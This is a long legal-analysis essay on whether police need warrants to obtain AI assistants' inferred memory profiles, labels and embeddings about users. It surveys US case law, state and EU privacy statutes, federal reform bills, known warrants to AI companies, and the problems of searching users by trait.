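The Seventh Circuit's decision on electricity readings is probably the best precedent for embeddings, since both reveal private details only to someone with the right software. Under the court's reasoning, it should not matter whether the police have run that software yet.

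The residents still lost. The court found the search reasonable without a warrant because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get. A detective who demands a summary does so to prosecute someone, so this part of the ruling should not help the government. The larger difficulty for the user is that the city's data collection counted as a search because the city is part of the government, so an AI company's collection is not yet a search.

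### A match that no person checked

Google scans attachments for known images of child sexual abuse. Its software computes a *hash*, a short code that two files will almost certainly share only if they are identical, and compares it with the hashes of images that employees have already identified. In 2015, four attachments to one of Luke Wilson's emails matched. Google's system reported them to the national clearinghouse for such reports, with a code for the category of image. No Google employee had opened Wilson's files. An investigator in San Diego then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

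If a private person searches something and tells the police, the police may generally repeat that search but not go beyond it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the government argued that the investigator had only repeated Google's search. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. The investigator had learned what the pictures showed, while the code gave only a broad category. Nobody at Google had looked at Wilson's images, although an employee had once looked at apparently identical ones.

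Suppose a safety system flags the invented user's chats and the AI company passes the flag to the police. Under *Wilson*, the police would need a warrant to open the chats if no employee had read them. But the Ninth Circuit did not say that the investigator needed a warrant to receive Google's code, the counterpart of the flag, and he could have used the code to apply for one. The decision therefore gives the source record more protection than the derived one.

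Whether *Wilson* would protect a memory profile is less clear. If the company sends the police a profile that its software wrote and no employee has read, the user could argue that the police are the first people to look at it, as the investigator was with the files in *Wilson*. The government would compare the profile to Google's code, as a description that a private company chose to pass on. The amount of detail ought to matter. Google's code put an image into one of a few categories. A detective who reads "Probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" learns most of what the chats would have revealed, so the profile is closer to the opened file than to the code.

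Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files flagged by a hash match. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth Circuit in 2020 let police open them without one, and a California appeals court upheld a state conviction of Wilson that rested on the files in the Ninth Circuit case. In 2024, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police need a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

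Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not easily extend to a summary. That court allowed the police to look at the file because a hash match makes its contents virtually certain. A language model's guess is far less certain. Someone who reads "probably pregnant" does not know what the user asked or whether she was asking for her sister, and would learn a good deal by opening the chats.

### Profiles that mix protected and unprotected data

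Advertising profiles and risk scores are closer to an inferred summary than any of the data in these cases. The company's software draws conclusions about a person from several kinds of record, for the company's own purposes. Alito discussed the combining of records in a footnote to his *Chatrie* dissent, noting that a company such as Google may offer phone plans, location services, payments and shopping, and has good reason to combine the data from all of them. He expected this to make it harder to draw lines between types of third-party record.

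For example, a company's software might label a user based on her chats, her phone's record of a trip to a clinic, and a record of her buying prenatal vitamins. After *Chatrie*, the police need a warrant for the location record, but under *Miller* they probably don't need one for the purchase record. The company may be unable to tell them which of the three sources led to the label.

The most workable rule would require a warrant if any protected record went into the profile. The government could fairly object that a single location point might then shield a whole marketing database. But the police could still subpoena the purchases and draw their own conclusions from them, which Scalia conceded is not a search. They would lose warrantless access only to conclusions the company reached with the help of data that already requires a warrant.

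| Case | Data | Who drew the inference | Protected? | Ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Kyllo* (2001) | Raw: heat from a house | Police | Yes | The device revealed details of the home |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Raw: cell-tower records | Police | Yes | Privacy of physical movements |
| *Naperville* (2018) | Raw: electricity readings | Nobody yet | Partly: a search, but reasonable without a warrant | Privacy of the home, weighed against the city's non-police purpose |
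| *Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Raw photographs, and tracks derived from them | Police contractor's analysts | Yes | What the whole of a person's movements reveals |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Raw files, and a derived category code | Google's software | Files yes; the court did not extend protection to the code | The investigator went further than Google had |
| *Seymour* (2023) | Raw: search history | Police | Yes, but the evidence stayed in | State right to privacy; possessory interest under both constitutions |
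| *Kurtz* (2025) | Raw: search history | Police | No majority; three justices said no | For those three, users share searches voluntarily |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Derived: location estimated from phone signals | Google's software | Yes | Privacy of location; users do not truly share it |

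## How legislatures and regulators treat inferences

Legislatures have dealt with inferences more directly than courts have, but mainly in laws about what companies may do with people's information. California's consumer privacy statute lists inferences as a kind of personal information, and Washington's health privacy statute covers inferred data by name. In California or Europe, a user whose assistant has stored the line "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" has a fairly clear right to obtain it. The Stored Communications Act, like most surveillance law, does not mention inferences, so if a detective asks for the same line, lawyers have to fit it into categories that Congress wrote in 1986.

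### California and Washington

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, lets Californians find out what personal information larger businesses hold about them. The statute's definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn from any of the information identified in this subdivision", which covers online activity, location and purchases, among other things. An inference counts only if the business drew it "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile can reflect characteristics such as preferences, psychological trends and intelligence.

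In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and one of his deputies, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded that consumers can demand inferences that a business generated itself. The state legislator who asked the question had suggested that the right might not extend to them, because it covers information a business has "collected", and a business does not collect what it produces. Bonta and Lee reasoned that the statute covers information collected *about* consumers, not just *from* them, so it makes no difference whether the business bought the inference or made it. They added that wrong or outdated inferences can be especially painful when they are sensitive, such as those about pregnancy.

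Consumers cannot demand every inference. Bonta and Lee give the example of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. They would not count the zip code as a profile. An assistant's memory is different because the company keeps the line about the pregnancy to describe the user and adapt later answers to her. The label "pregnancy, 0.87" should count too if the company uses it to predict what she will do or want. ChatGPT's summary page, which OpenAI says may omit some details, would not fully answer a formal request if the company stores other inferences about her.

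A business can withhold trade secrets, but it must show that the particular inference is a trade secret. Bonta and Lee pointed out that the CCPA requires a business to disclose what an algorithm produced about one person, not the algorithm itself. A company might have a better case for withholding an embedding if it could show that the embedding would help a competitor copy its model. It would struggle to argue that the embedding is not personal information, since California amended the CCPA in 2024 to cover "abstract digital formats".

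The right to know has some weak points. An attorney general's opinion does not bind California's courts, although they usually give it weight. Consumers can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, so if a company refuses a user's request, she has to rely on the state to enforce the law. The right to delete is also narrower than the right to know. Bonta and Lee describe it as covering information that a business collects *from* consumers, so a user who can see an inference may be unable to make the company delete it.

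Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects data that identify someone's past, present or future health, including reproductive health. It also covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", for instance by machine learning, so it would cover an inference that someone is pregnant based partly on bus times. A company generally needs consent to collect or share such data unless it must do so to provide something the consumer asked for, and people can sue over violations.

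### From *YS* to *Lindenapotheke*

The EU's GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to" an identifiable person, much as the directive before it did. The definition does not list inferences, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide how far it extends.

In *YS* (2014), three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked for the "minute", an internal note in which an immigration officer sets out an applicant's details and analyses the case. The court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them are accurate, and an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. A user can check an AI assistant's inferred summary that says she is pregnant, so the summary differs from the officer's analysis under the court's test, even though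 an AI company might compare the two because both contain someone else's reasoning about a person.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam wanted his marked script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments, if they are linked to the person by their content, purpose or effect. A model's guess about a user is an assessment of her in much the same sense.

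*OT* (2022) involved a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing a partner's name fell under the stricter rules for sensitive data, because the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation through an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". By the same reasoning, questions about nausea and due dates can be health data even before a model infers that the user is pregnant.

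Later rulings cover inferences that may be wrong. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the sensitive information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data about the customer even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. So if a European user asks about due dates for her sister and the assistant records that the user is "probably pregnant", the company probably still has to treat that record as health data about the user, and will usually need her explicit consent to store it.

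The court has also limited claims of secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used their data. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interests against the person's. Bonta and Lee, by contrast, thought the CCPA never requires a business to disclose a genuine trade secret.

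### Why these rights do not stop a legal demand

All these laws mainly restrain companies, and they generally give way to valid legal process. Bonta and Lee quote the CCPA's exceptions, under which its obligations do not restrict a business's ability to comply with other laws, answer a civil, criminal or regulatory inquiry, or cooperate with law enforcement. The GDPR lets a company process data when EU or national law obliges it to, and lets member states limit people's rights to protect criminal investigations. (Separate European rules govern demands for criminal evidence.)

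California and Washington have narrowed the exceptions for reproductive health information. In 2023 California stopped applying the CCPA's exceptions to information about accessing or searching for contraception, pregnancy care or abortion. The company must therefore honour the invented user's CCPA rights in full, but none of them lets her stop it from obeying a warrant. Washington's act lets companies disclose health data to help investigate or prosecute conduct that is illegal under Washington or federal law, and does not mention the laws of other states. A company could not rely on that exception to volunteer the pregnancy line to a detective from a state that bans abortion.

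Lawyers may still cite privacy statutes in a dispute over a warrant, although the way a state classified data in 2018 and 2020 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1986. For example, a prosecutor could point out that the CCPA lists inferences separately from the contents of emails and text messages, which might suggest that inferences are different from contents.

The user could cite the same statute under Gorsuch's property approach. Gorsuch relied partly on a Virginia computer crime law to conclude that Chatrie's location data were his own. A Californian could argue that her rights to see an inference, correct it and stop its sale make it at least partly hers. The argument is modest, because a right to see a record does not make someone its owner. Patients can usually see their medical files, but the clinic generally owns them.

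### A copy in the user's hands

When someone uses a right of access, a second copy of the inferences ends up in her inbox or on her laptop. The people in Dash and colleagues' study got their ChatGPT histories this way. A detective with a warrant for the laptop can read the copy on it without contacting the AI company. In a divorce, the husband's lawyer can ask her for the file directly, and the Stored Communications Act does not prevent this because it limits disclosure by providers.

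She may face such a demand even if she has never requested the file. In US federal civil cases, a party has to produce relevant documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and many courts treat a legal right to obtain a document as control of it. A privacy law that entitles the user to obtain inferences about her could therefore give her opponent a way to get them. The right is still worth keeping, since a user who cannot see an inference cannot correct it and may not know that there is anything to protect. But someone involved in a lawsuit might want legal advice before requesting a full export out of curiosity.

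### Surveillance statutes in California and Utah

California and Utah have surveillance statutes that probably cover an inferred summary without using the word "inference".

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), in force since 2016, protects "electronic communication information", a broad category that includes contents, times, locations and "any information pertaining to any individual or device participating in the communication". A line about the woman who sent the prompts fits that wording easily. A judge would not have to decide whether the line is the meaning of a message or a company's note about a customer, because the act protects both. Even "works nights", inferred from login times, would probably qualify. The act excludes basic subscriber information, and it has no counterpart to the "solely" limit that caused trouble for Snap and Meta.

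California police generally need a warrant, rather than a subpoena, to get such information from a provider for a criminal investigation. They normally have to notify the person they are investigating, though a judge can delay the notice. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence that the police obtained in breach of the act. Agencies can still use subpoenas in non-criminal matters if no other law forbids it.

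CalECPA's protection against voluntary disclosure is weaker. In *Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, filed for the ACLU in *Snap*, Snow, Ozer and Granick (2025) note that CalECPA allows a company to volunteer information unless another state or federal law prohibits it. CalECPA therefore does not stop a company from volunteering information if the Stored Communications Act does not cover that company. The ACLU had an interest in stressing this because it was asking the court to preserve the federal act's coverage, but CalECPA's text supports the point. An agency that receives volunteered information must still generally destroy it within 90 days unless the user consents or a court allows the agency to keep it. Snow and colleagues also point to the privacy right in California's constitution, which binds private companies. Its supporters told voters in 1972 that it would address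 the misuse of information properly obtained for another purpose.

CalECPA does not bind police from other states, so a 2022 California law may matter more for the invented user, who was asking about a clinic in another state. It bars communications providers based in California from handing over customer data under another state's warrant or subpoena if they know, or should know, that the investigation concerns an abortion that is legal in California. A company may find it difficult to recognise the purpose of the demand if the detective does not state it.

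Utah's Electronic Information or Data Privacy Act of 2019 has two relevant rules. The first requires a warrant for data that the owner has transmitted to a remote computing service. That rule fits the messages and the saved fact, but not a summary, which the user never transmitted. The second requires a warrant for any record a communications or computing provider holds about a customer, apart from basic subscriber records. An inferred summary and the label are both clearly records about a customer. Under the federal act, a prosecutor who successfully argues that the summary is a record needs only a 2703(d) order, but under Utah's second rule the prosecutor would still need a warrant. However, Utah cannot impose its rule on federal agents, and the rule covers an AI company only if the company meets the definition of a communications or computing provider.

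### Proposals to rewrite the federal act

Congress has considered a broader warrant rule for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service describes two nearly identical reform bills from 2015, one of them the Email Privacy Act. Both would have required a warrant for emails of any age held by either kind of provider. The House passed the Email Privacy Act 419 to 0 in 2016, but the Senate never passed it.

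Pell and Salgado propose a similar warrant rule for all contents. They would also require notice to users, give providers a clearer role in raising objections, and let courts exclude evidence for some violations of the statute, which the current act does not allow. Their new definition of "processing services" is meant to fit modern and future systems. If it plainly included a model's work on a user's prompts, it could settle much of the argument over whether the act covers AI companies. But a warrant rule for contents helps the user only if her summary counts as contents. Congress could remove that doubt with a short clause giving information derived from contents the same protection.

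A user also can't raise any of these arguments unless she knows about the demand, and a court order can forbid the provider to tell her. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) proposes letting customers appoint an independent "data proxy" in advance. Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, would let a provider that received a secret demand ask the court for permission to tell the proxy, who could then go to court on the customer's behalf. This could be quite useful for assistant memory, because the provider may not want to argue that a summary is contents while it argues the opposite in a privacy suit. Neither Kris's proposal nor Pell and Salgado's has been enacted.

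U.S. Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* on 12 March. The bill includes an updated version of the Email Privacy Act, and another section would require warrants for location information, web browsing records and search queries. *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill*, a press release from Rep. Lofgren's office, describes the bill as requiring federal law enforcement to get a warrant for "search and chatbot records". That phrase clearly covers a chat history. It may also cover a profile that software wrote from the history, but the wording does not settle this.

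The Senate bill's rules on intelligence databases would make that question more important. They would restrict officials from reading the results of searches about Americans when those results include the contents of communications or other information that would require a warrant in a domestic investigation. If police needed a warrant for an inferred summary, intelligence officials would face limits on reading it too. The bill's changes to the 1986 act would apply only to federal agencies. The bill would also renew section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major surveillance power, for four years. Congress deadlocked over renewing section 702, which lapsed on 12 June, as Tech Policy Press reported in its *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March, but Congress did not pass it before the lapse.

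### Chatbot bills and a privilege for AI chats

Most new chatbot laws do not address government access. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compares twelve state laws and finds that all share a basic structure. They typically set rules for conversations about self-harm, add protections for minors, and require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

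Even a bill that addresses government demands for data can leave inferences out. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines personal data to include "derived data, inferences, or unique identifiers", but its rule on government demands covers only "input data or chat logs". The government would need a wiretap order instead of an ordinary warrant to obtain those. Chats would then have stronger protection than emails, while inferences might have no new protection.

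The user's lawyer could argue that an inferred summary is part of the chat log, because the bill defines a chat log to include any "output generated by an artificial intelligence chatbot". This argument is fairly strong for a memory that the assistant saves during a conversation, but less convincing for a profile that a background process composes later. The bill also refers to "chat log or personal data" in several places, which suggests its drafters saw a difference between the two.

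The bill would do more for the user before any demand for her data arrives. A company could use personal data beyond the user's own input to shape its answers only if she had expressly asked for something that required it and had consented. On its face, that would rule out much of today's automatic memory. She could also require the company to delete both her chat logs and her personal data, but her right to a copy would cover only the chat logs, so the bill would not itself give her a copy of the company's inferences about her.

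Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act on 9 July, according to *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The bill tracker wtfvote.us (2026) lists its referral that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as the latest action. The Act follows a model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which legislators had introduced in seven states by July. The model has the same gap as the House bill between its definition of personal data and its warrant rule. According to its list of highlights, the model would prevent companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant, but the text only stops the government from *compelling* access. A company could still volunteer the chats unless another law forbade it.

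A legal privilege can keep a conversation out of court altogether, as it does for many conversations with lawyers and doctors, whereas a warrant rule determines how investigators can get it. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's chats with an AI chatbot. Arizona's legislature considered a different rule in House Bill 2410, which would make a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would have been.

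Alexander Kolodin, the sponsor of Arizona's H.B. 2410, argued that people need to speak frankly, even about things they have done wrong, to get good medical or legal advice (Sievers, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*, 2026). The House passed the bill 53 to 4 in February (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). A Senate committee held it in March (BillTrack50, 2026), and it had not become law when the session ended in June.

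There is a serious case against such a privilege. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege Code May Matter More Than Courts* cites the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that existing privileges protect relationships in which a professional has duties to the client and institutions can hold the professional to account. AI companies owe users no comparable duties and often reserve the right to reuse users' chats. The organisation adds that courts can order people to disclose even intimate diaries. But Kolodin's argument is strongest for people who cannot afford a lawyer or doctor, and the lack of professional duties could be a reason to impose them on AI companies that want the privilege for their users.

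Arizona's bill would have been hard to apply to an inferred summary because it protected a person's "communication with an artificial intelligence", and a summary is not itself a communication. A court could reasonably have protected the summary anyway, since a doctor's notes of what a patient said can be privileged too. But the invented user asked about buses as well as nausea and due dates, and only the last two are things people usually ask doctors about. The summary "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" combines both kinds of question, so a judge might have had to privilege "probably pregnant" and admit the rest.

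## How police and intelligence agencies ask for the data

An employee of the AI company is usually the first person who has to classify an inferred summary, working from a warrant that does not mention memory. A court may review that decision months later, if the user learns enough to object. The routine procedures for requesting and handing over data therefore matter a good deal.

### One demand from start to finish

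Suppose the detective with the tip about the clinic has found better evidence and wants the invented user's account. A careful detective starts with a preservation request. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, a provider must keep "records and other evidence in its possession" for 90 days when an agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. The detective does not need a judge's approval, because the company discloses nothing at this point. In its policy for government agencies, OpenAI (2026) promises to honour such requests and warns that it may not keep the records without one.

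Preservation, the first step, should include memory, since "records and other evidence" covers both contents and non-content records. Preservation matters more for memory than for email because software may rewrite a profile at any time. A copy made in February still contains "plans to travel in March" even after the live profile has changed and the user has deleted everything she can see. If the company's preservation tool copies only chats, the February wording may be gone before a warrant arrives.

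The detective then applies for the warrant by swearing a statement before a judge and attaching two lists, one of what the company must send and one of what the police may keep as evidence. Federal agents usually receive everything on the first list and then search it for items on the second. So if the first list includes a memory profile, they will read it even if it contains no evidence.

Standard wording often covers memory already. "All records associated with the account" plainly includes a profile stored under the user's account, whoever wrote it, and a warrant is enough whether or not the profile counts as contents. Other common phrases fit less well. Federal email warrants often ask for information "stored by an individual using the account", such as address books and calendars. The user arguably stored "Doesn't drive" when she asked the assistant to remember it, but she did not store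 "probably pregnant", which the assistant inferred. A company that read a demand for "all prompts and responses" literally would also leave out the profile.

Dates are another difficulty. OpenAI requires a request to state the period it covers, and says it provides only the data specified. Each message has a date, but a profile written in March may draw on chats from December. If a judge limits the warrant to January and the company includes the current profile, the police learn things from outside January because the profile can't be divided by month, so the limit does little for the user. An investigator who understands the product will avoid these doubts by asking for memory by name, including all saved versions.

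The detective submits the warrant through an online portal, and the company reviews it. OpenAI checks, among other things, that the request identifies the agent and the account and describes the records "with particularity". Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are too broad or vague. If the account belongs to a business customer, Anthropic generally asks the agency to go to that customer first. The reviewer can include memory without classifying it if there is a warrant, but with only a 2703(d) order has to decide whether the pregnancy line is contents, and sending it by mistake is hard to undo.

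Both companies promise to tell the user before they disclose anything, unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. To prevent this, the detective can ask a judge for a nondisclosure order. Section 2705(b) allows the judge to grant one if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. OpenAI says it notifies users once such an order expires.

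While the nondisclosure order lasts, only the company can object. Kris points out that the user cannot even assert attorney-client privilege. His "data proxy" proposal builds on the NDO Fairness Act, a bipartisan bill to restrict these orders. Summaries make privileged material harder to protect. Police who receive an email account can set aside messages to and from a lawyer's address, but if an assistant connected to Gmail has summarized the lawyer's advice in a line of the user's profile, that line has no address to filter by.

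Finally, an employee exports the data and sends it. Some of what the warrant covers may never reach the police because the export tool cannot find it. SpaceXSI, as the company behind Grok is now called, commits to disclosing only what it is "reasonably able to retrieve". A readable profile should be easy to retrieve, but an embedding or a label in a separate safety database may not be.

### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

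*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed in October 2025 that Homeland Security Investigations had obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. According to Heise's *Precedent*, the agency had been looking since 2019 for the person running at least 15 dark-web forums, some with child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some examples. One was a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another was part of a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

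Investigators used these harmless texts to identify the account. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that the request covered only the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses, which made it very unlikely to catch the wrong person. It sought the user's other conversations, along with names, addresses and payment data. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports instead that the agents had not asked for identifying information, because they believed they already knew who the user was. OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, so people outside the case can't tell whether it included saved memories.

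The agents identified a suspect without relying on the spreadsheet. The administrator had told the undercover agent about his medical examinations, his seven years in Germany and his father's service in Afghanistan. An assistant's memory tends to hold facts like these. The agents had to collect them over many conversations, but a good profile might have included most of them in a single paragraph.

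The FBI already had a suspect when it sought the second known warrant. In January 2026 it obtained a warrant for the Grok conversations of a man accused of stalking and threatening a couple, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The FBI received the prompts used to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The man had allegedly also used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which someone then sent to the husband's employer.

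Pfefferkorn sees the two warrants as signs that the federal government's policy is to get a warrant for AI chats. They are fairly weak signs, because prosecutors often get a warrant as a precaution, as the government said it had done in *Chatrie*. The warrant for the Grok chats is also sealed, so the public cannot see which law the FBI relied on.

More cases have followed, many of which involved no demand to an AI company. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, some of them civil. They warn that the real number is hard to know, because police need not present everything they obtain. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told them that the chats often come from phones whose owners let the police search them, though he said they shouldn't.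 In *Heppner*, the New York privilege case, agents took the defendant's chats with Claude from his own devices under a broader search warrant.

None of these accounts mentions inferred summaries, but police may still get them, since a search of a phone can include the memory page.

### What the companies require and how often agencies ask

OpenAI has the clearest published rule. It requires a warrant or equivalent for content, and a subpoena or court order for non-content data. Anthropic's policy calls for "valid legal process", with a subpoena and a warrant as examples, but does not specify which data each can obtain. EFF thinks the policy could "stand to be more precise". Anthropic's report on government requests gives search warrants as an example for content, and subpoenas and some court orders as examples for non-content data. Anthropic's practice may well resemble OpenAI's, but these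 examples are a weaker commitment than a published rule would be.

SpaceXSI's guidelines, like xAI's before them, have no separate rule for content, but X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* require a search warrant for the contents of communications. Someone who uses Grok inside X therefore has a firmer promise about her direct messages than about her questions to Grok. Google has said since 2013 that it requires a warrant for search queries and for private content stored in an account.

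How companies define content matters as much as the rules about it. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 gives "text or files input or output in connection with the use of OpenAI services" as examples of content. An inferred summary fits that wording reasonably well, because a model produced it in connection with the service. It fits poorly with OpenAI's examples of non-content data, which are names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history. Anthropic's examples of content are prompts and responses, which match a memory file less closely, although its non-content examples do not describe one either. Users would be safer if both companies named memory in their definitions, which they could do now without waiting for a court.

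| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Requests for content rose elevenfold in eighteen months, though the number is still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of its 75 content requests and 146 of its 224 non-content requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both of its content requests, which together covered eight accounts, but only seven of its 20 non-content requests. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts.

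These tables cannot show how often agencies obtain assistant memory. If a company counted a label such as "pregnancy, 0.87" as non-content data, disclosing that label would look the same in the tables as disclosing a billing address.

### Searching for people by trait

In a *reverse search*, investigators ask a company which users match a place, a phrase or a trait, instead of asking for a particular person's data. Geofence warrants search by place, and keyword warrants by search term. According to Pfefferkorn, geofence warrants came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. The warrant to OpenAI used the same technique, although it was meant to find a single account.

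A keyword search needs the words that people typed. The invented user never typed "pregnant", so a search of prompts for that word would miss her. A search of memory would find her, because the model has supplied the word. There are roughly three ways to run one:

- The company searches the text of saved profiles for "pregnant".
- It lists every user whose pregnancy label is above some score, such as 0.8.
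- It turns the phrase "pregnant and planning to travel" into an embedding *q*, compares it with each user's stored embedding *m*, and returns those for whom the cosine of the angle between *q* and *m* is above a cut-off *t*.

Someone has to choose the score or the cut-off, which isn't necessary when searching for an exact phrase. Lowering *t* a little could add thousands of people to the list. If the warrant doesn't specify *t*, an engineer at the company sets it and therefore decides who becomes a suspect.

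The lists would also contain many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of a million users are pregnant, and the software correctly labels 90% of them but also wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as pregnant, which would be quite good for guesses based on chats. A search would then return 9,000 pregnant users and 19,800 others, so fewer than a third of the people on the list would be pregnant. The others would include midwives, novelists and people asking on a sister's behalf, and even the correct matches would show only that someone had been pregnant, which is not a crime.

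The law professor Paul Ohm argues, in Pfefferkorn's summary, that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. The statute's wording gives his first argument some support, because the rule on records covers information pertaining to "a subscriber", which suggests that the agency starts with a customer and asks for that customer's data. The government can answer that the singular includes the plural here too, and that the act does not require police to know a subscriber's name. If a court accepted Ohm's first argument, a company that complied with a reverse search demand could itself be breaking the law, because a covered provider may disclose data under section 2703 only as that section authorises.

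A trait search raises another statutory problem when the company has not stored the trait. The company might have to run a model over every user's chats to judge, for example, whether each user is probably pregnant. The act provides for the disclosure of records, and it is a stretch to read it as letting police order a company to draw a new conclusion about each customer. The constitutional case against the search would also be stronger, because the company would be drawing the inference for the police.

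The constitutional objection concerns probable cause and particularity. In a reverse search, the place to be searched is arguably the whole database, and the police have grounds to suspect almost no one in it. Pfefferkorn quotes the former magistrate judge Brian Owsley, who says that traditional warrants "begin with a suspect", whereas keyword warrants reverse the process. Pfefferkorn's example is a search for everyone who looked up a street address, which could identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. *Chatrie* left the validity of such warrants to the lower courts.

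Investigators have a serious argument for these searches. In the Denver arson case, police had no suspects until a keyword search gave them a list of eight accounts. They can fairly say that when a computer scans a million records and reveals eight, police learn nothing about the rest. They can add that a judge approved the query and that the company can withhold names at first. The warrant to OpenAI also supports their argument, because two unusual prompts pointed to one person and it is hard to see who was wronged.

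But the argument depends on the query being rare and tied to the crime, like a search for a particular house just before someone burns it down. A trait such as "probably pregnant" is not rare or tied to the crime. A trait such as "plans to attack a school" is at least tied to a crime, which makes it the best candidate for a search of memory. However, OpenAI already scans chats for danger and reports some users itself, so the police would gain least from the trait search that is easiest to justify.

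Some assistants update their profiles of users, so police investigating abortions in a state with a ban could ask which users' entries changed from pregnant to not pregnant with no mention of a baby. The list would include women who had miscarried and women whose entries changed only because the model corrected an error. A California company could recognise the purpose of such a demand, which would help it refuse under the state's 2022 law.

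For now, much depends on how the companies respond. OpenAI says a request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and SpaceXSI has a similar requirement. Applied strictly, those rules would exclude any search by trait. But OpenAI did accept a warrant that identified its target by prompts, and Pfefferkorn asks what it will do when the prompts match several people. She also worries that prosecutors will look for a judge willing to sign. EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, to warn users in advance, and to publish how many bulk orders they receive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports do not list these orders separately.

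### Emergencies and reports by the companies

The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception lets a provider disclose both contents and records. The provider needs only a good-faith belief that the emergency requires disclosure, and it may refuse. OpenAI asks the agency to explain the emergency, why there is no time to get legal process, and how the data would avert the harm. It received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. It received 28 in the next six months, which suggests that police are learning to make these requests.

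A profile is especially tempting in an emergency because it takes seconds to read. If someone is missing and possibly suicidal, a line about where she planned to go could save her life, but it could also send the police to the wrong city if the plan was old or the model had misunderstood it. The chats behind the profile take longer to read but are safer to act on, so a company that sends the profile should send them too.

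AI companies also report users on their own initiative, far more often than agencies ask about them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child abuse reports, or about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079. Most of Anthropic's came from matches with known images, but 2,018 came from a classifier that flags previously uncatalogued images. In current practice, these classifier reports come closest to sending the authorities a model's inference about a user, although the inference concerns a file rather than the user's life.

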